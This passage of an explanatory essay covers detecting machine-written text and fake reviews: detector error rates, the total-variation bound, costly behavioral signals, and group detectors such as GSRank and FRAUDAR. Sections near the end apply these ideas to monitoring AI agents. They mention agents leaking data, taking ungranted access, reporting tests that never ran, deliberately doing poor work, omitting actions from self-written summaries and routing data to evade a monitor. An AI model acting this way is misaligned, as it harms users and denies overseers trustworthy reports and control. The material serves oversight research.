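Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave language models a single text and asked who had written it. On their 860-document sample, GPT-4o from 2024 was right 55% of the time, close to the 50% that Meng and colleagues found for the same model. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time.

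On a larger collection of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector trained for the purpose, each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. (One of the paper's authors works for Pangram's maker.) Pangram's true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 0.03%, but that would be good enough for most uses. In a smaller test in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and a competitor, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human-written and 200 machine-written texts.

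False positive rates can be much higher when the text or the detector changes. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram considered human, fifty times its rate on the older collection, although newer models may have written some of those articles. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine detectors to flag 1% of human documents and then paraphrased the documents, after which three of the detectors flagged between 14% and 20%. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested freely available detectors on Kazakh text. One of them flagged most of the human passages and tended to give them higher AI scores than machine-written ones.

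| Text by people | Detector | Flagged as machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 9,687 English documents (Desai and colleagues) | Pangram 4.1 | 0% |
| The same documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% |
| 812 recent news articles | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.5% |
| Paraphrased documents (*Attacking Only Half the Data*) | Worst three of nine | 14–20% |
| Kazakh passages (*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*) | mDeBERTa, a model fine-tuned on Kazakh, at its default threshold | 7.6% |
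| Kazakh passages | TMR RoBERTa, a public detector trained on English | 81.4% |

Recall also drops when a person supplies the ideas and a model writes or polishes the prose. In the small sample, Fable 5.2 recognized 96.5% of fully machine-written documents but 81.2% of these mixed ones. For ProseLens, a trained detector, the figures were 93.4% and 48.2%.

Some of these misses are hardly mistakes, because the benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a language model as machine prose. In one benchmark, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram defines machine prose differently, so Desai and colleagues didn't score it on this group. Mixed cases also cause false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI", but their error rates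 were much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as errors. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) likewise found high false positive rates, even for Pangram, under some definitions of machine-written text. Anyone buying a detector should ask which definition its advertised error rate is based on.

The 97% also cannot be assumed to hold for product reviews. Desai and colleagues used documents that averaged 751 words and included essays, news, fiction and academic peer reviews, but no customer reviews. The real Amazon reviews in Meng's experiment averaged 36 words.

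### A limit on any detector

Many researchers had expected detection to get worse as models improved, and there is a mathematical argument for this. It uses total variation distance, or TV, which measures how different two sources of text are. Take any set of texts, such as all those that contain the word "delightful". Work out how often the machine produces a text in that set and how often people do, and subtract. TV is the largest difference that any set can give. If M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that the machine and people produce text x, then

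TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

with the sum running over all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The texts that a detector flags are themselves a set. The machine lands in it with a probability equal to the detector's recall, and people land in it with a probability equal to the false positive rate. The difference can't be greater than TV, so

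recall ≤ false positive rate + TV

The curve behind AUC plots recall against the false positive rate. At best, it starts at a height of TV, climbs in a straight line, and reaches 1 when the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area it misses is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, which leaves

AUC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − TV)² = ½ + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues published this bound in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). For TV = 0.2, it gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. That figure understates the problem for a working monitor, which could catch at most 21% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1%. To catch 90% at that rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89. No amount of training data or computing power can overcome this limit, because it comes from the texts, not the detector.

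The bound is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledged that this is hard to check, because nobody can list the probabilities of all possible texts. They instead sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. By this rough measure, larger versions of GPT-2 were closer to human web text.

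For today's models, the same inequality gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector has 97% recall and a false positive rate of 0.01%, TV must be at least 0.9699. Machine and human writing therefore barely overlapped in the documents that Desai and colleagues used, and the assumption that better models would blend in has so far failed for ordinary long texts. This is probably because developers now train models further to give answers that people or automated graders prefer, which leaves a recognizable style, whereas GPT-2 learned only to continue text from the web. Fable 5.2 could also identify the company behind nearly every text by an Anthropic, Google or OpenAI model.

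This is only partly reassuring, because the benchmarks are fixed collections, while an operator with a reason to hide can switch to a generator whose style is less familiar. TV also depends on length. A review cut down to its opening can't be easier to classify than the full review, and it will often be harder.

### Many texts from one source

A single review may be too short to judge, but an account often has more than one. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* by pointing out that it applies separately to each observation. Someone investigating a social media account can treat its whole output as one large observation. The TV between two such collections approaches 1 as they grow, as long as the sources differ at all.

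Suppose a feature appears in 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones, which gives a TV of 0.2, as in the earlier example. With one text and equal numbers of each kind, the best rule is to call the text machine-written if it has the feature, which is right 60% of the time. With 25 independent texts from one source, the rule is to call the source a machine if at least 13 have the feature, and accuracy rises to about 85%. The last column below shows the same detector when only a tenth of accounts are machines.

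| Texts per account | Accuracy | Flags that are right if 10% of accounts are machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 25 | 85% | 38% |
| 101 | 98% | 84% |

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that the number of texts needed grows in proportion to 1/TV². If the feature appeared in 55% and 45% of texts, TV would be half as large, and it would take about 100 texts to do what 25 did before. So the two papers don't contradict each other. As Schnell explains, one is about what happens when the sources move closer together, and the other is about how much evidence can make up for that.

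Both conditions in the example, independence and a common source, are hard to meet on a review site. Texts written from the same template repeat each other's clues. If each pair of texts has a correlation of 0.1 on the feature, 25 of them give about as much evidence as seven independent ones, and accuracy drops from 85% to 71%. An operator who spreads reviews over many new accounts leaves only one or two texts in each, so the site cannot pool them until it works out which accounts belong together. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, report a similar problem on video platforms, where moderation focused on content fails because coordinated groups generate a unique variant each time.

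This is easier for an AI developer, whose logs record which model produced each output. Pooling thousands of sessions can show that one version of a model oversells its work more often than another. It can't show which sessions were bad, because the method classifies sources, and a model that misbehaves in 2% of its sessions is a single source of both good and bad sessions.

### Machine-written, false or deceptive

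Research on fake reviews has often treated three questions as one: whether a machine wrote the text, whether its claims are false, and whether its author means to deceive. The answers can differ, as a few invented cases show.

| Review | Machine wrote it? | False about the product? | Meant to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer's honest opinion, tidied up by a chatbot | In part | No | No |
| A buyer confuses two models and criticizes the wrong one | No | Yes | No |
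| A hired writer describes a hotel stay that never happened | No | Yes | Yes |
| A shop owner, posing as a customer, describes the shop accurately | No | No | Yes |
| A seller's bot invents a happy customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, "fake" meant machine-written. The British government report they cite calls a review fake if it doesn't reflect a genuine experience and aims to mislead, whoever or whatever wrote it. A perfect detector of machine text would therefore miss fake reviews by hired human writers and flag honest buyers who used a chatbot. As more customers use chatbots to help write their reviews, more of the reviews it flags will be honest.

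The 77-feature classifier that did so badly in 2017 had learned to recognize reviews that Yelp found suspicious, but Yao and colleagues tested whether it could recognize machine-written ones. Neither its failure nor Pangram's success in 2026 shows whether wording is useful for detecting paid human reviewers.

Schnell lists four steps from a detector's score to an accusation: the text resembles machine writing, a machine probably wrote it, a particular person used the machine, and that use broke a rule. A detector can support at most the first two. Each of the others needs separate evidence, such as drafts or a supervised test. For reviews, a purchase record is the obvious evidence to add, but the buyers in Osborne's account of the fake-review trade, who receive the product free, would often have one.

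Detectors are now best at telling whether a machine wrote a text, which has no value when the monitored party is an AI model, because everyone already knows that it did. The important questions are whether the model's report is false and whether the model was trying to mislead. Its logs are often enough to settle the first question, but the style of a false sentence may not reveal intent.

A developer can question the source of a text, which a review site can seldom do. Schnell contrasts a finished text, which is fixed, with Alan Turing's imitation game, in which the questioner chooses each question in light of the last reply. In terms of the bound, good questions can increase the TV between an honest source and a dishonest one. A developer can question a model after a suspicious answer, rerun the task with one detail changed, or read any reasoning the model wrote down. Each of these adds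 evidence that the original text didn't contain, though a model that has learned what the questions are for may also change its replies.

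## Choosing behavioral signals that are costly to fake

A spammer can easily rewrite a review, but some of the conduct around it is harder to change. Accounts take time to age, purchases cost money, and a product's average only goes up if somebody posts high ratings. Behavior can also be informative, since the classifier that matched Yelp's filter 86% of the time relied mostly on it. But some behavioral signals are as easy to fake as wording, so anyone choosing among them needs to know how hard each is for a spammer to change.

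### The main signals and the honest people who trigger them

A product that someone is promoting often gets many reviews at once. The simplest measure of such a burst is the number of reviews in a time window, such as a week, and the change since the previous window. Rahman, Carbunar and colleagues (2015), in *To Catch a Fake*, compared each day with a Yelp business's own history. They took the daily counts of positive reviews, found the values a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the list (Q1 and Q3), and flagged any day above

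Q3 + 3 × (Q3 − Q1)

The limit for one car dealer was nine positive reviews a day. A sale or a mention on television can cause the same kind of spike, and so can the review site itself. Yelp holds events at local businesses for its "Elite" members, who write popular reviews, and encourages them to review the event instead of the venue. Rahman and colleagues studied 149 of these events and found that two weeks after an event, twice as many host venues had gained significantly in rating as had lost.

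Accounts have bursts too. Mukherjee, Kumar and colleagues, in *Spotting Opinion Spammers using Behavioral Footprints*, a 2013 study that shares some researchers with the Yelp one, scored each reviewer by

burst = 1 − (days from first review to last) / 28

and gave a 0 to anyone active for more than 28 days. Someone who reviews a few Christmas presents in one weekend and never comes back scores close to 1. Anyone with a single review scores exactly 1. The study left out reviewers with fewer than three reviews because they offer too little behavior to judge, which excludes many casual customers but also any spammer who uses an account once or twice.

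Rating deviation is the gap between a rating and everyone else's average, divided by 4, the largest possible gap:

deviation = |rating − average of other ratings| / 4

Mukherjee and colleagues treated anything above 0.63 as suspicious, a gap of just over 2.5 stars. An honest customer who gives one star to a popular product because their copy arrived broken will exceed that threshold. A fake five-star review exceeds it only if the other ratings average below about 2.5, and sellers who buy reviews rarely have ratings that bad. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) followed about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers in Facebook groups. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw the sellers recruiting, although earlier campaigns may have raised that average.

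Entropy measures how spread out the ratings in a window are:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of reviews that give i stars. Entropy is 0 if all the ratings are the same and 2.32 if all five are equally common. Suppose a product gets 20 honest reviews in a month: ten with five stars, four with four, two with three, one with two and three with one. Their entropy is 1.92. Adding 20 fake five-star reviews lowers it to 1.27. A very good product has low entropy every month, so *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2018) also uses the change in entropy since the previous window and the KL divergence between the window's ratings and the product's past ones. These measures can still flag an honest seller who has just fixed a fault and now gets uniformly high ratings.

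Account age and history are the usual way to tell a regular customer from a throwaway account. Rahman and colleagues used the account's age, its number of friends and reviews, the number of businesses within 50 miles that the person had reviewed, photos, check-ins and other users' feedback. Their classifier was 94% accurate on 426 fake and 410 genuine reviews. However, they had picked the genuine reviews partly because the writers were established members, and the fake ones partly because the accounts had no photo or a copied one. The classifier may therefore have learned to separate established members from newcomers, even though honest reviewers are also newcomers when they start.

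Amazon marks a review as a "verified purchase" if its records show that the reviewer bought the product there. Reviews by people who received the product as a gift or bought it in a shop don't get the mark.

### What a spammer gives up to look ordinary

If two signals separate fake from honest reviews about equally well today, the better choice is the one that would take the spammer more money or time to fake, or would make the campaign less effective if faked.

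| Signal | What a spammer gives up to look ordinary |
|---|---|
| Nickname, hour of posting, length of review | Almost nothing |
| Account age and history | Time, or the price of an older account |
| Verified purchase | Money for the product, tax and fees |
| Size of a burst | Time, because the campaign takes longer |
| Mix of ratings | Effect, because each fake raises the average less |

A spammer can change anything in the top row without affecting the campaign. But the campaign's goal is to raise a product's average rating, which the site calculates from the individual ratings, so the spammer can't achieve it without changing the mix of ratings.

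Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, turned this rule into a way of setting a classifier's weights. In their model, a person gains w for each unit by which a signal changes, where w is the weight that the classifier puts on it. Changing the signal by m units costs ½cm², so small changes are cheap and large ones increasingly expensive. The person does best by choosing

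m = w / c

Putting a large weight on a signal that is easy to fake therefore leads people to change it a lot. The method picks the weights that will predict best after everyone has made these changes, even if other weights would fit the original data better.

To measure how hard different phone habits are to change, the researchers had 1,557 people in Kenya install an app that recorded their phone use, and paid them to change particular habits. For each extra cent offered per action, people sent about 24.5 more texts a week but called only about 0.5 more people during working hours. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones because they depend on someone else. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

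The app then offered people money if it guessed, for example, that they were high earners. When people knew the rule behind the guess, an ordinary classifier's performance fell by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for one whose weights took the costs into account. The classifiers were weak to begin with, as the three-signal rule for income explained only about 2% of the differences between people. Nobody in the study faked signals professionally, either. The exact percentages probably don't carry over to review fraud, but the experiment is good evidence that the cost of changing a signal can be measured and is worth using.

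### The price of a verified purchase

Verified purchase looks like an ideal signal under this rule because it requires an actual sale. He and colleagues worked out what that sale costs. In the Facebook groups, the reviewer buys the product on Amazon, posts five stars, and gets the money back from the seller. But Amazon has already passed most of the price on to the seller, so the real cost of one review is

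cost = production cost + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's commission) + any payment to the reviewer

They put sales tax at 6.56%, the PayPal fee at 2.9% and Amazon's commission at 8% for some categories. If a $25 product costs $15 to make and the reviewer gets only a refund, one fake review costs the seller $19.37. Sellers offered reviewers an extra payment for about 15% of the products, averaging $6.24.

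An unverified review can be far cheaper. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (University of Cambridge, 2025) reports that passing Amazon's phone check for a new fake account costs $0.12 on average. That price doesn't include writing the review or keeping the account active, but the gap is still very large.

A verified purchase costs least for the sellers that a site most wants to stop. The seller of the $25 product makes $8 on each ordinary sale after Amazon's commission, so a fake review pays for itself if it brings in 2.4 extra sales. A rival who spends $20 making a better product and charges the same price needs 8.1 extra sales. Requiring a verified purchase does more to prevent attacks on competitors, because the attacker pays the full price and the victim keeps the profit.

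The fake reviews bought in these groups carried the "verified" mark. The sellers recruited only people who had already posted reviews, which also weakens account history as a signal. Still, requiring a purchase makes each fake more expensive, which matters when a campaign needs many.

### Raising a rating from 3.5 to 4.0

How many fakes a campaign needs depends on how obvious the spammer is willing to be. Suppose a product has n honest reviews averaging r, the spammer wants an average of T, and the fake reviews average a. The number of fakes needed is

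q = n × (T − r) / (a − T)

If a product has 100 reviews averaging 3.5 stars, a spammer who posts only five-star reviews needs 100 × 0.5 / 1 = 50 of them to raise the average to 4.0. That many perfect ratings will lower the entropy and stand out from the product's history. Reviews averaging 4.2 stars look much more ordinary, but the spammer needs 100 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 250 of them, so hiding from the rating signal makes the volume signal five times as large.

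Posting 250 reviews instead of 50 also makes the campaign five times as expensive. At $19.37 each, the total rises from about $970 to about $4,840, and the seller would need about 605 extra sales to recover the larger amount. If the site accepted reviews from anyone with a new account, the phone checks for all 250 would cost $30. Watching the mix of ratings therefore works best on a site where each additional review is expensive.

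Rahman and colleagues tried to turn this trade-off into a guarantee. They proved that raising the average rating of a business with n honest reviews by half a star takes at least n/7 fake reviews. They also proved that if n is more than 49 and the honest reviews arrive at a steady rate, such a campaign must produce more positive reviews than any ordinary period would. The n/7 minimum is for a business rated one star. At 3.5 stars the campaign needs n/2 fake reviews, so it should be even easier to detect.

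Rounding weakens the guarantee. Yelp displays averages to the nearest half star, so a business at 3.5 needs to reach only 3.75 to be shown as 4.0. With 100 honest reviews, that takes 20 five-star fakes instead of 50. A business at 3.74 needs just one, and no volume signal will catch a single review. A monitor can compensate by checking businesses just below a rounding point more closely. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a long enough campaign can also change what counts as normal for a business, which is why they combined spike detection with signals about the reviewers.

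### Retraining on simulated evasion

Ge and colleagues tested the trade-off with a simulation based on 383 Amazon products and 327 Yelp restaurants. A program generated fake ratings that raised a product's average while keeping chosen signals within that product's normal range. The detectors then scored each week of Amazon ratings and each month of Yelp ratings for signs of a campaign.

The simulated spammers could not evade many signals at once and still gain much. Only nine combinations of signals seemed worth evading. To evade those that included the mix of ratings, the spammers had to post some negative reviews, which worked against the campaign. Evading these combinations also did little to improve the product's average rating or ranking, and the program often couldn't find a workable plan for doing it.

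Campaigns that ignored the mix and kept only volume and changes in the average within bounds did much better. Ge and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that some evasions "can fail all detection signals". Against the hardest of the nine, the best single signal still did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.75 on Amazon and 0.69 on Yelp. But picking that signal requires knowing which evasion is coming.

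Their remedy, DETER, is a logistic regression trained on simulated campaigns of all nine kinds. The table gives its AUC when the nine kinds were equally common and when every campaign was of the hardest kind.

| Detector | Amazon, mixed | Amazon, hardest | Yelp, mixed | Yelp, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal, chosen in hindsight | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Plain average of the signals | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
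| DETER | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Retraining gained only 0.02 or 0.03 over the best single signal on mixed campaigns, and was 0.01 worse on the hardest Amazon campaigns. The plain average is a fairer comparison because a site could use it without foreknowledge. Retraining beat that average by 0.05 on the hardest Amazon campaigns and by 0.10 on the hardest Yelp campaigns. On Yelp, training a separate classifier for each evasion and taking the highest score did better than DETER against the hardest evasion, reaching 0.78, but it reached only 0.67 on the mixture.

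DETER put consistent weight on the number of reviews and the change in the average, both of which are hard for a spammer to avoid when trying to raise a rating. Ge and colleagues argue that this makes DETER safe to publish. Their evidence is limited because the same program generated the training and test campaigns, and a real spammer might try something the program doesn't.

The simulation also gave the detectors plenty of history. Every Amazon product in it had at least 1,000 reviews, while the median product that He and colleagues caught recruiting reviewers had 45. With so few reviews, it is much harder to tell what a normal week looks like.

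### Finding spammers without labels

DETER learned from simulated campaigns, but Mukherjee and colleagues looked for real spammers without any labels. They assumed that reviewers form two groups with different habits and treated membership as a latent variable, one that is not observed and must be inferred. In the model, each reviewer has a hidden "spamicity" between 0 and 1, the chance that any one of their reviews is spam. The model used nine features, including bursts, rating deviation, copied text, extreme ratings and reviews posted soon after a product's launch.

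The method starts by labeling every review at random. It then goes through the reviews one by one and draws a new label for each, using

weight for spam = (share of the reviewer's other reviews now labeled spam) × (how common this review's features are among reviews now labeled spam)

and the matching weight for "honest". After thousands of rounds, reviews with similar habits end up together, because each new label makes the two groups a little more distinct.

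For example, a reviewer might have nine other reviews, six of them currently labeled spam. With a small correction to avoid shares of 0 or 1, the first term is 7/11 for spam and 4/11 for honest. The tenth review gives an extreme rating and nearly copies another review of the product. In the model's final estimates, 86% of spam and 36% of honest reviews have extreme ratings, and 42% of spam and 7% of honest reviews are near-copies. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.230 for spam and 0.009 for honest, so the review has about a 96% chance of being labeled spam.

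The researchers ran the model on 50,704 Amazon reviewers and asked three employees of online shopping companies to judge some of them. On average, the judges considered 39 of 50 people sampled from roughly the top 1% of the ranking to be spammers, compared with five of 50 from the middle and none from the bottom. Simply adding up the nine features put 32 spammers in the top 50, so most of the success came from the features. The judges had seen the reviewers' posting patterns, so they weren't fully independent of the model. As a separate check, a classifier that used only wording distinguished reviews by the top 5% from those by the bottom 5% with 77% accuracy.

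Interpreting one group as spammers depends on the researchers having chosen features that spammers share, because the mathematics alone doesn't identify spammers. Some honest people share those features too. The model's "honest" group included people who liked to review new products first, and people who reviewed a product again after discovering they had installed it wrongly.

Several of the features that best separated spammers from other reviewers have since become easy to change. The most similar pair of reviews by a typical spammer had a similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.09 for other reviewers, but a language model can now write a different review every time. One version of the model assumed that reviewers with no verified purchases had a spamicity of about 5/6 and everyone else about 1/6, which raised the number of spammers in the top 50 from 29 to 33. The same assumption would assign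 the lower spamicity to paid reviewers from the Facebook groups that He and colleagues studied.

### Actions that an AI agent cannot leave out

Computer security teams apply a similar rule to intruders. *Definitions*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense at the American research nonprofit MITRE, describes a signal's robustness as the time, resources and money an adversary needs to evade it. For example, an intruder can create a scheduled task, which makes Windows run a program at a set time. A detection rule that looks for one particular command will miss tasks created another way, but the record Windows makes when a task appears is harder to avoid. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) recommends listing the ways to carry out an attack and counting how many a rule detects, for instance two out of eight.

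Developers can sort the actions in an AI agent's logs the same way. Some actions are necessary for the harmful result, and others are incidental. These examples are invented.

| Harmful result | Bound to the result | Incidental |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data leaves the company | Reading the data and sending something out | File names, choice of tool, stated reason |
| The agent gets access that nobody granted | A change in permissions, or use of someone else's password | The command it used |
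| A report describes tests that never ran | No test run in the log | Confident wording |
| Deliberately poor work | No particular action | Time spent, number of steps |

Money and time limit a spammer but hardly limit an agent, because the agent doesn't pay for its attempts and can make another in seconds. A developer can restrict an agent somewhat by capping what it may spend or how often it may try, but mostly has to watch for actions the harm requires.

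Who keeps the record also matters. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense recommends data sources that an attacker can't easily manipulate. For an agent, that means a log kept by the system that executes its commands, because the agent can leave things out of a summary it writes itself.

Feffer warns that hard-to-avoid signals may also be very common in harmless work. Agents routinely read confidential files and send data out because users ask them to. Suppose one session in 10,000 leaks data, and 5% of harmless sessions also combine these two actions. A monitor that flags the combination catches every leak, but only about one flag in 500 is right. Suppose the monitor also requires that the data go to a destination the company has never used before, and that 80% of leaks and 0.1% of harmless sessions meet both conditions. About one flag in 14 is then right, but the monitor misses a fifth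 of the leaks, and an agent that can send the data through a service the company already uses will avoid being flagged.

Deliberately poor work is the hardest case in the table because it may involve the same actions as an honest failure. To detect it, a developer has to compare the agent's results with what it achieves on similar tasks or under different conditions.

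## Finding accounts or agents that work together

A seller who wants 50 fake reviews can have 50 accounts post one five-star review each, and each account will look like a satisfied customer. Volume, rating deviation and similar signals measure how unusual a single account is, so they weaken as an operator divides the work among more accounts. Group detectors look for overlap between accounts, because the accounts still have to praise the same products, usually around the same time, and someone who sells reviews for a living will want to reuse the same accounts.

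### Three accounts with the same taste

*Spotting Fake Reviewer Groups in Consumer Reviews* (Mukherjee, Liu and Glance, 2012) gives an example from Amazon. In December 2004, accounts named Big John, Cletus and Jake each gave five stars to the same three products (two music-recording programs and an aquarium screensaver). Two posted on December 4 and the third on December 8. All three were among the first to review these products and had reviewed nothing else. Their reviews don't copy one another, and for five of the nine, every reader who voted found the review helpful.

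Each account looks unremarkable by itself. Each posted all its reviews in a single day, which would earn it the maximum burst score, but many honest occasional reviewers would get the same score. The accounts are suspicious because all three reviewed the same three products. One person may have controlled all three, but the method treats them as a group either way.

### How often strangers match by chance

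To judge a match like this, a monitor's builder needs to know how often it would happen innocently. Suppose that 50,000 reviewers each pick 3 of 40,000 products at random, which is roughly the size of the Amazon data that Mukherjee and colleagues used. The number of pairs of reviewers is

50,000 × 49,999 / 2 ≈ 1.25 billion

and the number of possible sets of three products is

40,000 × 39,999 × 39,998 / 6 ≈ 10.7 trillion

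Dividing the first by the second gives an expected count of about 0.0001 pairs that share all three products. If people really chose this way, a single matching pair would be almost conclusive evidence that the two accounts work together.

Reviewers aren't equally likely to choose every product, because some products are far more popular than others. If a tenth of the reviewers choose their three at random from the same 100 bestsellers, there are 12.5 million pairs of reviewers among them but only 161,700 possible sets of three products, so about 77 pairs will match. Fans of one brand produce even more matches. If 200 people each review the same three Apple products, they form 19,900 matching pairs.

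Comparing dates helps, but less than it seems to, because people often review several purchases in one sitting. Two reviews posted at random times in a year have about a 2.2% chance of falling within four days of each other. If people reviewed the three products at independent times, three such coincidences would be needed, which would cut the 77 pairs to 0.0008. If they reviewed all three in one sitting, only one would be needed, and 1.7 pairs would remain.

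| Assumption | Matching pairs expected |
|---|---|
| 50,000 reviewers choose 3 of 40,000 products at random | 0.0001 |
| 5,000 of them choose from 100 bestsellers | 77 |
| The same, with all three pairs of dates within four days | 0.0008 |
| The same, but each person posts all three reviews at once | 1.7 |
| 200 fans review the same three products | 19,900 |

The assumption also fails for prolific reviewers, even when none of the products are bestsellers. Two people who have each reviewed 300 products chosen at random have about a 39% chance of having reviewed at least three of the same ones.

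### From shared products to a ranking

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for groups of reviewers using frequent itemset mining, a technique shops use to learn which goods customers buy together. They treated each product as a shopping basket and its reviewers as the goods in it. The program kept every set of two or more reviewers who had all reviewed at least three of the same products. It found 7,052 such groups among 53,469 reviewers.

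These were only candidates, so eight employees of online shopping companies judged them. Working separately for about eight weeks, they labeled 2,431 groups as spam, not spam or borderline. Their averaged votes put 38% of the groups on the spam side and 62% on the other. About 1,500 groups were therefore apparently innocent, whereas random choice would produce almost none. That count is somewhat inflated, because one set of five people can contain up to 26 overlapping groups, but the random model still fits real shoppers badly.

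The judges' agreement was 0.79, compared with 0.11 for the three students who read single hotel reviews. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the higher agreement to judging groups, which lets a judge compare several people's conduct. That is probably part of the reason, but the judges also had posting dates, the members' other reviews, verified-purchase marks and a list of warning signs. *Spotting Collective Behaviour of Online Frauds in Customer Reviews* (Dhawan, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2019) later reported agreement of 0.81 and 0.79 among three experts who labeled individual reviewers using published guidelines. Records of conduct and shared instructions may therefore raise agreement more than seeing a group does. Shared instructions can also lead judges to agree on wrong labels.

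The next step was to describe each group by eight indicators. They cover how close together the members posted, how far their ratings differed from other people's, how similar their texts were to each other, how much members reused their own texts, how early they reviewed, what share of a product's reviewers they made up, how many members there were, and how many products they shared. For timing, the formula is

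time score = 1 − (days from the group's first review of a product to its last) / limit

with 0 for anything beyond the limit. The limit that fitted the labels best was 2.87 months, or about 87 days, so the three Amazon accounts score about 0.95. Similar wording between members separated spam groups from the others best of all, but language models have since weakened that signal.

A list of indicators misses the connections between groups. If two groups look equally suspicious but one shares members with a third group that is plainly fake, it deserves a higher score. The ranking method, GSRank, handles this by passing suspicion around. Every group starts with the same score, and then

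product's score = sum over groups of (how suspiciously the group treated the product × the group's score)

member's score = sum over products of (how suspiciously the member treated the product × the product's score)

group's score = sum over members of (how closely the member worked with the group × the member's score)

The method then works in reverse, from groups to members to products to groups, rescales the scores and repeats. The scores had stopped changing noticeably after 96 rounds.

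GSRank had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.86 for the best alternative. With a stricter threshold of 0.7 on the judges' spam score, the AUCs were 0.95 and 0.88. Classifiers that used only wording, or only the average behavior of individual members, did poorly. So did ranking by "helpful" votes, because readers often found the fake reviews helpful.

The 0.93 overstates GSRank's performance for two reasons. The judges' list of warning signs included reviews posted close together, which GSRank also uses as an indicator, so the score partly measures agreement with that list. The test also covered only groups that had already reviewed three products in common, which excluded an unknown number of accounts that worked together only once or twice.

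Passing suspicion around can also harm honest people. The sums only add suspicion, so a prolific customer who falls into many groups by coincidence can collect a little from each. A site that uses such a ranking should check what a person did before penalizing them for apparent links to others.

### Blocks that extra reviews can't hide

An operator can make each account look more ordinary by having it review popular products as well. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, call this camouflage and designed a detector that it doesn't weaken. They treat accounts and products as points, with a line wherever an account has reviewed a product. A block is any set of accounts together with any set of products, and its score is the average suspiciousness

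score = (total weight of the reviews inside the block) / (accounts + products in the block)

A review counts for less if the product is popular. For a product with d reviews, each has a weight of 1 / log(d + 5). (The formula can also include prior suspicion of particular accounts or products.)

Suppose 50 accounts all review the same 20 products, each of which also has 50 honest reviews. With natural logarithms, each fake review has a weight of 0.215. The 1,000 fake reviews have a total weight of 215, and dividing that by the 70 points (50 accounts and 20 products) gives a score of 3.07. A bestseller with 1,000 reviews from 1,000 different people scores only 0.14.

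If each of the 50 accounts adds 100 reviews of other products, the block's score stays the same, because none of the new reviews falls inside the block and its total weight and size don't change. This is true only because a review's weight depends on the product's popularity. If the weight depended on how many reviews the account had written, the extra reviews would cut the score by a third. The operator can still lower the score to 0.98 by using 200 accounts that each review 5 of the 20 products, but that takes four times as many accounts for the same number of fakes.

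Checking every possible block would take far too long, so FRAUDAR starts with all accounts and products and removes one at a time, always the one with the least review weight attached to it. It continues until nothing is left and then returns the highest-scoring set it passed through. That set always scores at least half as much as the best possible block. The proof is short:

1. In the best block, every member must have at least as much weight attached as the block's score. Otherwise removing that member would raise the average.
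2. Consider the moment just before the program removes its first member of the best block. Everything else still in the set has at least as much weight attached as that member, so every point in the set has at least the best block's score.
3. Adding up the points' weights counts each review twice, once for its account and once for its product. The set's average is therefore at least half the best score.

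The guarantee covers only the score of the returned block, so the program will return a tight community of honest fans if it outscores a fraud ring. How much fraud can go undetected depends mostly on how dense the densest honest block is. Hooi and colleagues calculated that on TripAdvisor, 50 fake accounts working for 100 products would have to write fewer than 2% of the possible reviews to stay below the limit, which is less than one fake review per product on average. The calculation assumes that at least half of each product's reviews are fake. The limit was looser on Amazon.

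In tests on Amazon data with planted fraud, FRAUDAR's F1 was above 0.95 with or without camouflage, as long as each fake account reviewed at least 4% of the products being promoted. This was a fairly easy test because, even at 4%, the 200 fake accounts added 1,600 reviews to only about 2,400 real ones.

The stronger evidence comes from Twitter. In a 2009 record of 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that followed a set of 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links present. The researchers then inspected samples of accounts without knowing which ones the program had flagged, using profiles and tweets, which the program hadn't used. Of the followers in the block, 57% were fraudulent, suspended or deleted, compared with 25% of accounts with similar follower counts and 12% of accounts in general. Because the labels came from different evidence than the flags, this result avoids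 the circularity in the Yelp and GSRank tests. It also shows that being in a dense block isn't enough to prove an account fraudulent, since 43% of the sampled followers showed no such sign.

### Later detectors and AI-written profiles

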